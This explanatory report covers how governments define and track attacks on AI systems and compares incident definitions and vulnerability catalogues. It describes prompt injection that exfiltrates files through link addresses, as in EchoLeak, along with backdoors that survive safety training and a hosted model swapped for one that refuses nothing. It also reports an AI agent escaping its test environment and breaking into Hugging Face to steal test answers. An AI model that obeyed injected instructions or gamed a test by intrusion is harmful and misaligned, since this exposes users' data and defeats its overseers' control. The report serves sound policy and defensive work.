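# How governments track attacks on AI systems, and the case for mandatory disclosure

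## Attacks on AI systems and what it means to track them

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that undermines the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The target may be a spam filter, a face-recognition check, a chatbot, or an agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks). Attackers trick these systems with hostile input, corrupt the data or code that goes into them, or copy or steal them. As of December 2026, governments learn of such attacks from public catalogues of software flaws, voluntary reports from companies, and reports that a few new laws require from some developers.

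Attacks carried out with AI differ from attacks on AI, though news reports often cover the two together. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency NIST, separate incidents in which AI is the object of an attack from incidents in which AI is the subject, the thing that does the harm. In July 2026, for example, AI was the attacker when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Such events matter for tracking attacks on AI mainly because some databases and laws group both kinds together.

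### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify damage by which of three properties it affects. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) takes its definitions of these properties from the International Organization for Standardization. Confidentiality means that no unauthorised person or program gets the information, integrity means that the system is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can reach and use the system on demand.

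The things to keep confidential in an AI system include the training data, the prompts users type in, and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A recent breach involved users' prompts. Over several months in 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique set of fake login keys. If anyone tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt an outsider had read. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three companies that run models for others showed signs of a leak. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many such companies, dropped three of them after its own investigations, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

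An attack on integrity leaves the system running but changes what it does. Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to openly available models, suffered one in November 2026. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an unauthorised party replaced a hosted model with a copy that hardly refused anything. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original had refused 198 of 240 and the substitute refused none. Scores on two tests of ability did not change, so a customer who checked only the model's ability would not have noticed the replacement for 53 hours.

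Availability fails when legitimate users cannot get an answer in time. An attacker can cause this without flooding a server. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a short hidden instruction that makes a model do a long, useless task before it replies.

### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for NIST, which published it in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025, to give the field a common vocabulary. They classify an attack by the attacker's goal, by the stage at which it happens (training or deployment), and by what the attacker knows and controls. Newcomers may be confused that they write "privacy" where other security specialists write "confidentiality", and that for generative AI they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which a user gets around the developer's restrictions on a model. They cover only attacks that exploit the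 statistical nature of machine learning, and leave ordinary break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies. That scope is reasonable for research but too narrow as a guide to what governments should track, because it excludes cases such as the theft of a model from a badly protected server.

In the taxonomy, evasion means hostile input that makes a model misjudge what it is shown. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. Real attackers tend to use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, some with masks or deepfakes, by people seeking pandemic unemployment benefits. Other attackers cropped, masked or blurred images to try to get fake login pages past a commercial phishing detector.

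Prompt injection is the most important kind of hostile input for language models. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or message, and the model follows them when it processes that material for somebody else. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and the material it processes through the same channel, with no reliable marker to distinguish them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They call the hidden-text version "indirect" prompt injection because the victim is usually the model's own user and the attacker never interacts with the system directly. None of the defences they review gives full protection, and they advise designers to assume that injections will sometimes succeed.

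Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users corrupted it in less than a day. Attackers also sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. Both systems kept learning from the public after release, so attackers could easily feed them bad data. Developers train large language models on text from very many websites, and an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed web domain that appears in a training set and put new content there. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers the bad behaviour in a model that otherwise looks normal. Researchers have built backdoors that survive later rounds of safety training.

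Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. Developers call the same technique distillation, and use it legitimately on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The copy is not exact, but it may be good enough for the attacker. Theft of weights means copying the model file itself, which gives the thief the whole model. The thief can then retrain it to remove its refusals, or study its inner workings to design better attacks on the public version. Bieringer and colleagues note that practitioners often lump extraction and theft together, since a competitor ends up with the model either way. This is a problem for anyone keeping records, because limiting queries helps only against extraction and securing the file helps only against theft.

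The remaining attacks go through the software supply chain or the computers that AI systems run on. AI products depend on free code libraries, models and datasets made by other people, and rented machines. An attacker who compromises any of these may reach every product that depends on it. Raunak and Cihon count such compromises as attacks on AI, including those of cloud services, specialised chips and firmware.

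### Four sample attacks

Four simplified cases show how differently a definition or a law can treat attacks that all seem, at first sight, to belong together.

In the email case, a stranger sends an employee of a company that uses an AI assistant a message containing instructions the employee cannot see. When the employee later asks the assistant an ordinary question, it retrieves the message along with others and follows the hidden instructions to collect internal files and send them out. Microsoft 365 Copilot once had a flaw that would have allowed this. Reddy and Gujral show in *EchoLeak* how a single crafted email could get past several of Microsoft's safeguards, including a classifier built to catch injected prompts. In the more familiar form of the trick, Willison explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the assistant writes the private data into a link's address and a click sends it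 to the attacker, but EchoLeak needed no click. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. EchoLeak was therefore a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whereas the email case supposes that someone did exploit one.

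In the hypothetical stolen-weights case, an intruder enters a developer's network and copies the weights of an unreleased model. The developer's services keep running, and no visible harm follows. A shortage of public examples would be weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and the developer still has its own copy.

In the poisoned-package case, an attacker slips tampered code into a package in a public software repository, and many AI products install it. On 24 March 2026 this happened to LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program talk to many language models through one interface. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the two malicious versions to a campaign that began five days earlier, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner. The attackers used a maintainer's compromised account, according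 to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The library had around 97 million downloads a month, and Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gives an early estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials. The malicious code searched for passwords and access keys and did nothing specific to machine learning. It is also unclear whether the maintainer, the repository, or each firm that installed the package should report such an attack.

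In the copying case, thousands of accounts query a model to clone it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Any single query could pass for normal use, but Anthropic reports that it recognised the campaigns by their volume, their repetitiveness and the narrow set of skills they targeted. Anthropic is a competitor of the three firms and was also arguing for export controls on chips. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Because nobody broke into anything, specialists disagree about whether to class this kind of copying as theft, misuse or breach of contract.

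### What "tracking" can mean

People who call for better tracking of attacks on AI may mean any of several activities, and a system built for one can be useless for another.

Some tracking records weaknesses. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry in CVE, the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities, although it has no known victim. Other tracking records events that affected someone, such as the LiteLLM compromise. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security, with separate checklists for ongoing attacks and new vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*.

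Warning others is a separate job, and speed matters more to it than completeness. When the LiteLLM news broke, a firm needed little more than the package name and two version numbers to find out whether it was exposed. Investigation takes longer and requires access to logs, staff and sometimes suspects. Prime Intellect published exact times and test scores for its swapped model, but Faisal (2026) points out in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that it did not say how the attacker got in or how many requests the altered model answered. The last job is publishing counts, which legislators and insurers need to know whether attacks are becoming more common. A count can wait for months and leave out every name, but it is of little use unless everyone reporting uses the same definition of an incident. A warning has to go out while the facts are still uncertain, so the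 same form rarely works well for both warnings and counts.

Governments can track an attack only if someone notices it, and a duty to report cannot cover attacks that the victim has not discovered. Vassilev and colleagues list detecting an attack in progress as an open problem in the field, and cite a proof that spotting hostile inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. The leaks that Dragos found came to light because outsiders had spent months laying bait.

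### Confidential reports and public disclosure

A confidential report of an incident goes to an authority and is not published, while anyone can read a public disclosure. People use "mandatory disclosure" loosely for both, which confuses the debate because the main objections to one often do not apply to the other. A company that fears for its reputation loses much less by telling an agency than by telling its customers. But customers and independent researchers learn nothing from a report that the agency keeps confidential.

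Private reporting can be followed by public disclosure. Aim Labs, the research team that found EchoLeak, told Microsoft about it in January 2025, and the public learned of it in June, when Microsoft had a fix in place. Companies with similar information may choose different audiences. In February 2026 OpenAI complained to a committee of the US House of Representatives about distillation by DeepSeek, as Just Security reports, while Anthropic published its findings on its website.

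Telling affected customers about an attack is a step between reporting it to an authority and disclosing it to the public. OpenRouter notified affected customers about the leaking providers, but by 1 December 2026 it had not named the three it dropped. After the model swap at Prime Intellect, OpenRouter emailed the affected customers, and one of them posted the email publicly. Nine days after the swap ended, Prime Intellect published its own notice, which only just counts as public disclosure because the page's code contains an instruction for search engines not to list it.

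### The bodies that recur

- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, protects US civilian government networks, exchanges threat information with companies and sponsors CVE.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes US technical standards and guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models.
- The AI Security Center belongs to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and works on defending AI systems against foreign adversaries.
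- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency.
- The NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations on security and helps them respond to serious incidents.
- The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks.
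- MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI.
- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI incidents monitor that lists the Hugging Face break-in.

If all four sample attacks happened tomorrow, some of these bodies would hear of some of them, depending on the wording of a definition, a company's willingness to report, or luck. The questions are how much governments now miss, and whether a legal duty to disclose would give them enough additional information, and help enough other potential victims, to justify the burden on reporting companies and the risk of revealing information to attackers.

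## What counts as an AI security incident

Four definitions of an AI incident were in use or under discussion in 2026, and the same attack can meet one definition but not another. CISA's test is whether an AI system was in danger. A group of researchers and company security specialists also considers whether harm followed. The test in a US Senate bill is whether an event raised a risk, and the OECD's is whether AI caused harm, with or without an attacker. Anyone drafting a reporting requirement has to pick one of these tests or write another, and the choice determines which companies have incidents to report.

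### The wording of the four definitions

CISA's definition comes from its January 2025 playbook, and NIST used it as a working definition in May 2026. As Raunak and Cihon quote it, an event is an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" any of an AI system's three security properties "without lawful authority". The definition also covers any other system that the AI system enables or creates, and the information stored on any of these systems.

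Under "jeopardizes", an incident only has to put the system in danger, even if nobody loses anything. "Imminently" extends the definition to attacks that have not succeeded yet, and "without lawful authority" excludes testers hired by the owner. The definition mentions neither an attacker nor a motive, but Raunak and Cihon describe the category it belongs to as "adversarial compromise", which implies both. If an engineer carelessly exposes a folder of training data, the exposure may therefore meet the definition but fall outside the category.

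Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, set a higher bar. Their group includes staff of Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm and of Germany's federal cybersecurity office. For them, an AI security incident is an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and also leads to at least one of four harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
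- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An attack that the defences stop does not count, because it has affected nothing. A successful attack that hurts nobody does not count either. In practice, the reporting form that goes with the definition adds a further condition. It asks for evidence that somebody caused the event on purpose, to confirm that it was a security incident. Half of the experts the group consulted had wanted that question.

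The list of harms comes from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the four. Experts and officials developed the definition over more than 18 months of discussion, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. It is meant for governments concerned with AI accidents of every kind, so it does not mention attackers or security. Perset and Aranda class near misses separately as AI hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. They interpret harm broadly, counting an organisation's financial losses and damaged reputation as harm to property.

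Counting only incidents that involve an attacker greatly reduces the total. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 that appeared in the media, of which 95% involved no attacker. Only eight or nine would have counted under a definition that required one. The true share of attacks was probably higher, since a company can keep a break-in quiet more easily than a chatbot's public mistake.

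Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, defines an AI security incident as an event that "materially increases" the risk that a system will operate in a way that lets an unauthorised party extract information about its behaviour or characteristics. An event also qualifies if it materially increases the ability to manipulate a system to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an "adjacent" one. The bill separately defines an AI safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk that a system's operation will endanger life, health, property or the environment, whether or not there is an attacker.

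Under this wording, an event can count as an incident before anything has gone wrong. Read literally, the wording even covers publishing a working attack method, because more people can then manipulate the system. Most security engineers would call that disclosing a vulnerability. The bill defines vulnerabilities separately, so the drafters presumably meant to distinguish them from incidents.

The bill's extraction clause also has a gap, because it covers information about the AI system but not information from users, such as the prompts that leaked from companies behind OpenRouter. A leak like that would be a security incident under the bill only if it also made some system easier to manipulate. It plainly counts under CISA's definition, which includes dangers to information stored on an AI system.

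The bill would give NIST 180 days after enactment to publish criteria and examples clarifying how much counts as "materially," but companies would not have to follow them.

### NIST's two categories

On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incident management, partly to work out definitions and a taxonomy. The White House's AI Action Plan had asked NIST to bring AI into the standards for incident response, which covers containing an incident and recovering from it. Raunak and Cihon opened the day by turning their distinction between AI as object and AI as subject into two categories. "AI under attack" covers adversarial compromise of an AI system's security and uses CISA's definition. "AI-induced incidents" cover harm from misuse or malfunction. The working definition for these is close to the OECD's and requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. They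 gave a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon as an example of misuse, and invented facts and flattery that encourages a user's delusions as examples of malfunction.

The categories therefore differ in threshold as well as subject. An attack counts once it puts a system in imminent danger, but misuse counts only after it has done harm, so a failed attempt to get bioweapon instructions out of a model is not an incident, even though nearly poisoning the same model's training data is. There is a practical case for this difference, because a developer who waits for harm before investigating a break-in may have lost the logs by then. Still, a government could be more interested in a failed request for bioweapon instructions than in many attacks on AI.

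NIST plans a workstream for each category. The one on attacks will update existing cybersecurity practice, and the one on misuse and malfunction will produce new recommendations, with particular attention to national security and public safety. The workshop's sessions and discussion groups were divided the same way.

Abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* partly support handling attacks on AI within ordinary cybersecurity. Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that responders can apply their usual planning cycle to new assets such as models and training pipelines. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike was more cautious, because AI infrastructure is often unlogged and traditional investigative methods were not designed for it. This also matters for defining an incident, since without logs a company may be unable to establish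 that an attacker affected its model, let alone that harm followed.

The division between attacks on AI and misuse works worst for copying. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack on AI, but they classify a "threat actor" using distillation to train an uncensored version of a model as misuse. That is understandable, because the danger from an uncensored copy lies in what people later do with it. But the developer of the original sees only the queries. In the copying case, it can study what thousands of fraudulent accounts asked and perhaps infer which skills the copier wanted, but it can't learn whether the copier plans a cheaper product or a model that refuses nothing. It would have to guess the copier's purpose to know which guidance to follow. NIST's own taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, avoids the problem by treating extraction as an attack whatever the copier's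 purpose.

### The sample attacks under each definition

The verdicts in this table rest on the wording alone, and several would change with the facts.

| Sample attack | CISA's definition, used by NIST | Bieringer and colleagues | Warner bill | OECD definition (Perset and Aranda) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email case: hidden instructions make an assistant send out internal files | Yes | Yes, if the leak does harm | Yes: the sender gains the ability to manipulate the assistant | Yes, if the leak does harm |
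| Stolen-weights case: an intruder copies an unreleased model and no visible harm follows | Yes | Only if the loss of intellectual property is itself a harm | Probably: the thief can study the model to plan attacks on it | No: the AI system did not cause the loss |
| Poisoned-package case: tampered code in a shared library steals passwords and keys | Yes, for AI products that ran the code | Yes, if the AI product's security suffers and harm follows | Probably, if the keys give access to an AI system | Probably not: ordinary code did the stealing |
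| Copying case: thousands of accounts query a model to clone it | Arguable: nobody broke in | Arguable, and the developer must show a loss | Probably: an outsider extracts information about the model's behaviour | Arguable: the developer must show a loss or an infringement |

The definitions disagree most about the stolen weights. Under CISA's definition, the theft is an incident as soon as the intruder has the file, because the model is no longer confidential. Under the definition by Bieringer and colleagues, whether the theft counts depends on what "harm" means. If it means some later injury, such as a rival product or a crime committed with the copy, the theft is not yet an incident and may never become one that anybody can prove. If infringing the developer's rights is enough, as Perset and Aranda's notes on the same list of harms suggest, almost every theft of weights meets the harm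 test immediately.

The OECD's definition excludes the theft for a different reason. The harm has to come from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and copying a model file from a server involves none of these. If the intruder had used an AI agent to break in, the same theft could count, because the use of an AI system would have led to the loss. A government that wants to know how often attackers succeed against AI developers needs to count the theft in both cases.

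The Warner bill probably covers the theft of the weights, but only through its manipulation clause, because someone who has the weights can study them to find inputs that fool the public version. The extraction clause concerns information that leaks through a system's operation, and copying a file does not involve running the model. It would be odd for lawyers to have to argue that the theft counts, since most people would consider it one of the most serious AI security incidents.

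### Harder cases

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write an obscene poem, then closes the window. The chatbot's integrity arguably failed, since it did something its developer had forbidden. It is less clear that the user acted "without lawful authority", because breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily illegal. The poem harmed nobody, so neither Bieringer and colleagues nor the OECD would count it. Under the Warner bill, one private jailbreak hardly increases anyone's ability to manipulate the model, but posting the prompt on a popular forum might.

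McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, would count the poem as a security incident. McGregor, who runs the public AI Incident Database, told the NIST workshop that it is a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. The limit to hosted models matters because someone who runs an openly available model on a home computer may have no operator's rules to break. But McGregor also co-authored the definition by Bieringer and colleagues, which would exclude the poem because it caused no harm.

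In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that circulates safety information among leading AI developers, classifies both jailbreaks and data poisoning as vulnerabilities. This is convenient for developers, who would have fewer incidents to report, but it makes sense for jailbreaks. A prompt that works once will usually work again, and the developer needs to hear about the weakness more than about each person who exploited it. The classification is less convincing for data poisoning because, although a model's exposure to bad data is a weakness, a poisoning attack is an event in which someone puts bad data into a training set at a particular time.

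Findings by a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, are easier to classify. CISA's phrase "without lawful authority" excludes them, Bieringer and colleagues would record them as vulnerabilities, and the OECD would record them as hazards if the weakness could plausibly lead to harm. Outside researchers who test a product uninvited have a weaker claim to authority, although their purpose may be the same. Under the Warner bill, whether a finding counts as an incident depends on who learns of it. A private report helps the developer fix the flaw, whereas a public one may give attackers a method before the fix is ready.

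Whether a blocked attempt counts as an incident under CISA's definition depends on the word "imminently". If a filter deletes a malicious email on arrival, the assistant was never in much danger. If the email gets through, and the attack fails only because the assistant did not happen to retrieve it, the definition plausibly applies. The OECD would call that near miss a hazard, and Bieringer and colleagues would not record it as an incident. A register that accepted every blocked attempt would mostly measure how carefully companies log what their filters block, so the company with the most thorough logs would appear to be attacked most often.

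The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify than any of these, because an AI agent attacked an AI company without being told to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, which it had been testing on a set of hacking problems with some safeguards turned off. The models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

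For Hugging Face this was an intrusion, which fits NIST's category of attacks because that category includes compromises of the infrastructure AI systems run on. It is less certain that this was an attack on an *AI system*, since the intruder took data and credentials and apparently left the models alone. For OpenAI the same event was a malfunction. Raunak and Cihon's list of malfunctions includes "specification gaming", in which a system achieves its literal goal in a way nobody wanted, such as by stealing the answers to a test. The break-in therefore belongs to both of NIST's categories, and different guidance applies to each company.

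A test that depends on intent is also hard to apply. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that experts disagreed about whether the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said it had not, because it did what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair in the sense that OpenAI had clearly not intended the result. In both accounts, nobody at OpenAI set out to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face also could not have stated the attacker's motive when it published its notice, because OpenAI had not yet come forward. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not yet cover AI agents or the offensive use of AI, and they are consulting another 20 experts on an extension to agents.

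*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) raises a related difficulty with NIST's main guide to incident response. The working definition covers incidents in which an AI system is the victim or target. In other incidents, the only AI involved is the attacker's, and the victim may be a company that uses no AI. Nelson, a NIST computer scientist who co-wrote the guide, asked the workshop what guidance would suit those victims.

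The OECD's monitor counts the Hugging Face break-in as an AI incident. Its entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), classes the break-in as direct harm to property and organisational assets, caused by an AI agent. The break-in qualifies because the intruder was an AI, and the monitor would not have recorded it if a human had taken the same credentials. The monitor also has a separate entry on the escape of OpenAI's models, so anyone who counts entries will count this break-in twice.

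### Small, late counts or large, arguable ones

Under a harm test, few incidents are recorded, and often only long after the attack. The victim has to discover the attack, trace its consequences and decide that they amount to harm, and a company that fears bad publicity has a reason to decide that they don't. Neutral readers also find harm hard to judge. When three members of Bieringer's group classified the same five incidents, they disagreed most about harm, though two of them had much less background in the subject than the third.

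Still, a harm test keeps trivial events out of the statistics, and legislators can learn something from a count of harms that they can't learn from a count of near misses. Near misses can also still be recorded, since the OECD files them as hazards and Bieringer and colleagues keep a separate record of vulnerabilities. But a theft of model weights that has done no recognised harm fits neither category used by Bieringer and colleagues. It is not an incident under their definition, and it is not a vulnerability, because a vulnerability is a weakness and a theft is an event. They could record the weakness in the developer's network but not the theft itself.

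Under a risk test, the theft counts as an incident on the first day, but companies would file many more reports and there would be more argument about each. Two careful companies could suffer the same attack and disagree about whether it "materially" increased a risk. If only one reports it, the totals partly reflect how cautious each company's lawyers are. The Frontier Model Forum urged the NIST workshop to define incident reporting "with precision" and warned against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. The Forum has an interest in a narrow definition because its supporters would have to file many of the reports, but vague wording would also hurt the agency that reads them.

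Supporters of a risk test can answer that examples make vague words usable, and that Warner's bill orders guidance from NIST for this purpose. They can also argue that over-reporting does less harm than under-reporting when the aim is to warn others. An agency can set aside a trivial report, but it cannot warn anyone about a theft that the developer has not reported because it is still assessing the harm. That argument is persuasive for warnings but much weaker for statistics, because many doubtful reports make it harder to see whether attacks are becoming more common.

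A workable test for counting incidents falls between the two, keeping CISA's "actually" and dropping its "imminently". An event would count when an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability had really failed, whatever the consequences. That would include stolen weights but not blocked emails. To keep the obscene poem classed as a nuisance, a rule would have to exclude jailbreaks that affect only the user who tried them. Harm could go in a separate field, which the company could mark "unknown" at first and fill in months later. The form that Bieringer and colleagues designed already has separate questions about security impact and harm, so only their definition would need to change.

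## Vulnerability catalogues and why AI flaws fit them badly

Security specialists launched CVE, a public system for recording software flaws, in 1999, long before anyone tried to define an AI incident. Other databases have since developed around it. The system handles an AI flaw well when the flaw resembles an ordinary bug in a particular product. It has trouble with weaknesses that nearly all models share, and its designers never meant it to record thefts.

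### From discovery to public record

A flaw can go through six steps, although most flaws never reach the last.

1. Somebody finds the flaw and tells the supplier. The finder normally agrees to keep quiet for a while so that the supplier can prepare a fix.
2. A numbering authority gives the flaw a CVE number. Most authorities are suppliers who number flaws in their own products, but researchers, national response teams and bug-bounty companies can also become authorities.
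3. The authority publishes a record. It has to name at least one product that is or may be affected, and the type of weakness.
4. The authority or another body scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10.
5. NIST lists the record in its National Vulnerability Database. For some records it also adds details such as the affected products, which companies use to decide what to fix first.
6. If attackers use the flaw, CISA can add it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

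The supplier has a lot of control over the second step. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the numbering authority closest to the product, often the supplier itself, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, that body has another 72 hours to get someone else to number it. Where the supplier has no numbering authority of its own, MITRE (2026) typically assigns the number as a last resort.

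Few of these steps are legal duties. CVE is a voluntary programme, and an authority that breaks its rules risks losing the right to assign numbers. The catalogue of exploited flaws has more force, because a 2021 CISA directive ordered US civilian federal agencies to fix every listed flaw by a deadline, but private companies can ignore it. Under the CVE rules, authorities are also not supposed to number a flaw that nobody intends to make public, so a company that quietly repairs a hosted chatbot leaves no CVE record.

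### Three AI flaws in the system

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot behind the email case, went through most of the process. Microsoft is a numbering authority for its own products, and the flaw's number is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers before it became public, so customers had nothing to install. They could learn from the record that the flaw had existed, but not whether anyone had exploited it. Without evidence of an attack, EchoLeak did not qualify for the exploited catalogue.

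CVE-2024-3303, a prompt injection flaw in the code management platform GitLab, fits the system better. According to the copy of the record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, an attacker could use the flaw to extract the contents of a private issue (a discussion thread about a piece of work). It affected versions from 16.0 up to the three releases that fixed it, so an administrator could look up a version number and know whether to upgrade, as with an ordinary bug. CISA added an assessment that rated the technical impact "total" and exploitation "none".

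In May 2025, CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to its exploited catalogue. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. It is serious, but an attacker can exploit it without fooling or even interacting with a model. Counting the AI products in the catalogue would therefore show that attackers break into AI software, but would show much less about whether they attack models.

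### The catalogues in late 2026

CVE nearly lost its funding in April 2025. CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE, which runs the programme, was about to lapse when CISA extended it for 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025). In January 2026, the CVE Board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted by CSO (2026). Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites sources who believe the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The funding looks safe for now, but even Board members find the contract opaque, according to a summary on daily.dev, *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*.

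A 2022 EU directive required ENISA to build a European vulnerability database, which opened in May 2025. The directive came before the scare, though the same summary counts the database among the responses to it. The database gives flaws its own numbers and links them to CVE numbers, so Europe has a partial fallback if the US programme fails. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws.

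Volume is now a bigger problem than money. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records in 2026 by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. No single laboratory accounts for much of it. VulnCheck credits Anthropic, which runs a large programme of this kind, with 442 records, about 0.5% of the total.

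NIST had fallen behind well before this. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would stop trying to analyse every record. It now prioritises flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact and labels the rest "lowest priority". It also shelved its backlog of unanalysed records published before March 2026, except where a flaw meets the new criteria and staff have time. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. For AI products, that authority is often the supplier, which has an interest in a low score. A flaw in a little-known AI library may also go without a product list unless a user emails NIST to request one.

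Some of the new records are false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from a single online repository, yet they reached the national database. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, for which more than 700 people registered, some participants described a tenfold increase in reports, and many complained of duplicates, false positives and exhausted staff. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security objected to the alarm, arguing that CVE exists to name flaws and that the list is growing partly because more organisations now look for flaws and report them.

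In August NIST asked for ideas on modernising its database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*), and Senator Warner's bill would order changes to both CVE and the database. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find with AI, mostly in other people's software. It would do little for anyone who finds a flaw in one of these companies' models.

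### How many records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) provides the most thorough count. It used a team of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, with one agent critiquing another's classifications. The system labelled about 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in code libraries. The remaining third, about 0.52% of all records, involved attacks on the model's behaviour of the kind that NIST's taxonomy describes.

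Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found four AI-related records for 2024, all involving prompt injection, and 13 for part of 2025. The company searched the national database for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, and left out secondary tools such as website plugins with AI features. Maugeri's total, which covers a longer period, is more than a hundred times larger. Neither total is a good measure of how vulnerable AI is, but Maugeri's is more useful because it separates library bugs from attacks on models.

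Many AI security problems never get a CVE number. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions among developers on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number. Several discussions may concern the same bug, and others may be requests for advice, so the true share of AI flaws without a number is certainly smaller than 99.9%, though probably large.

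### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

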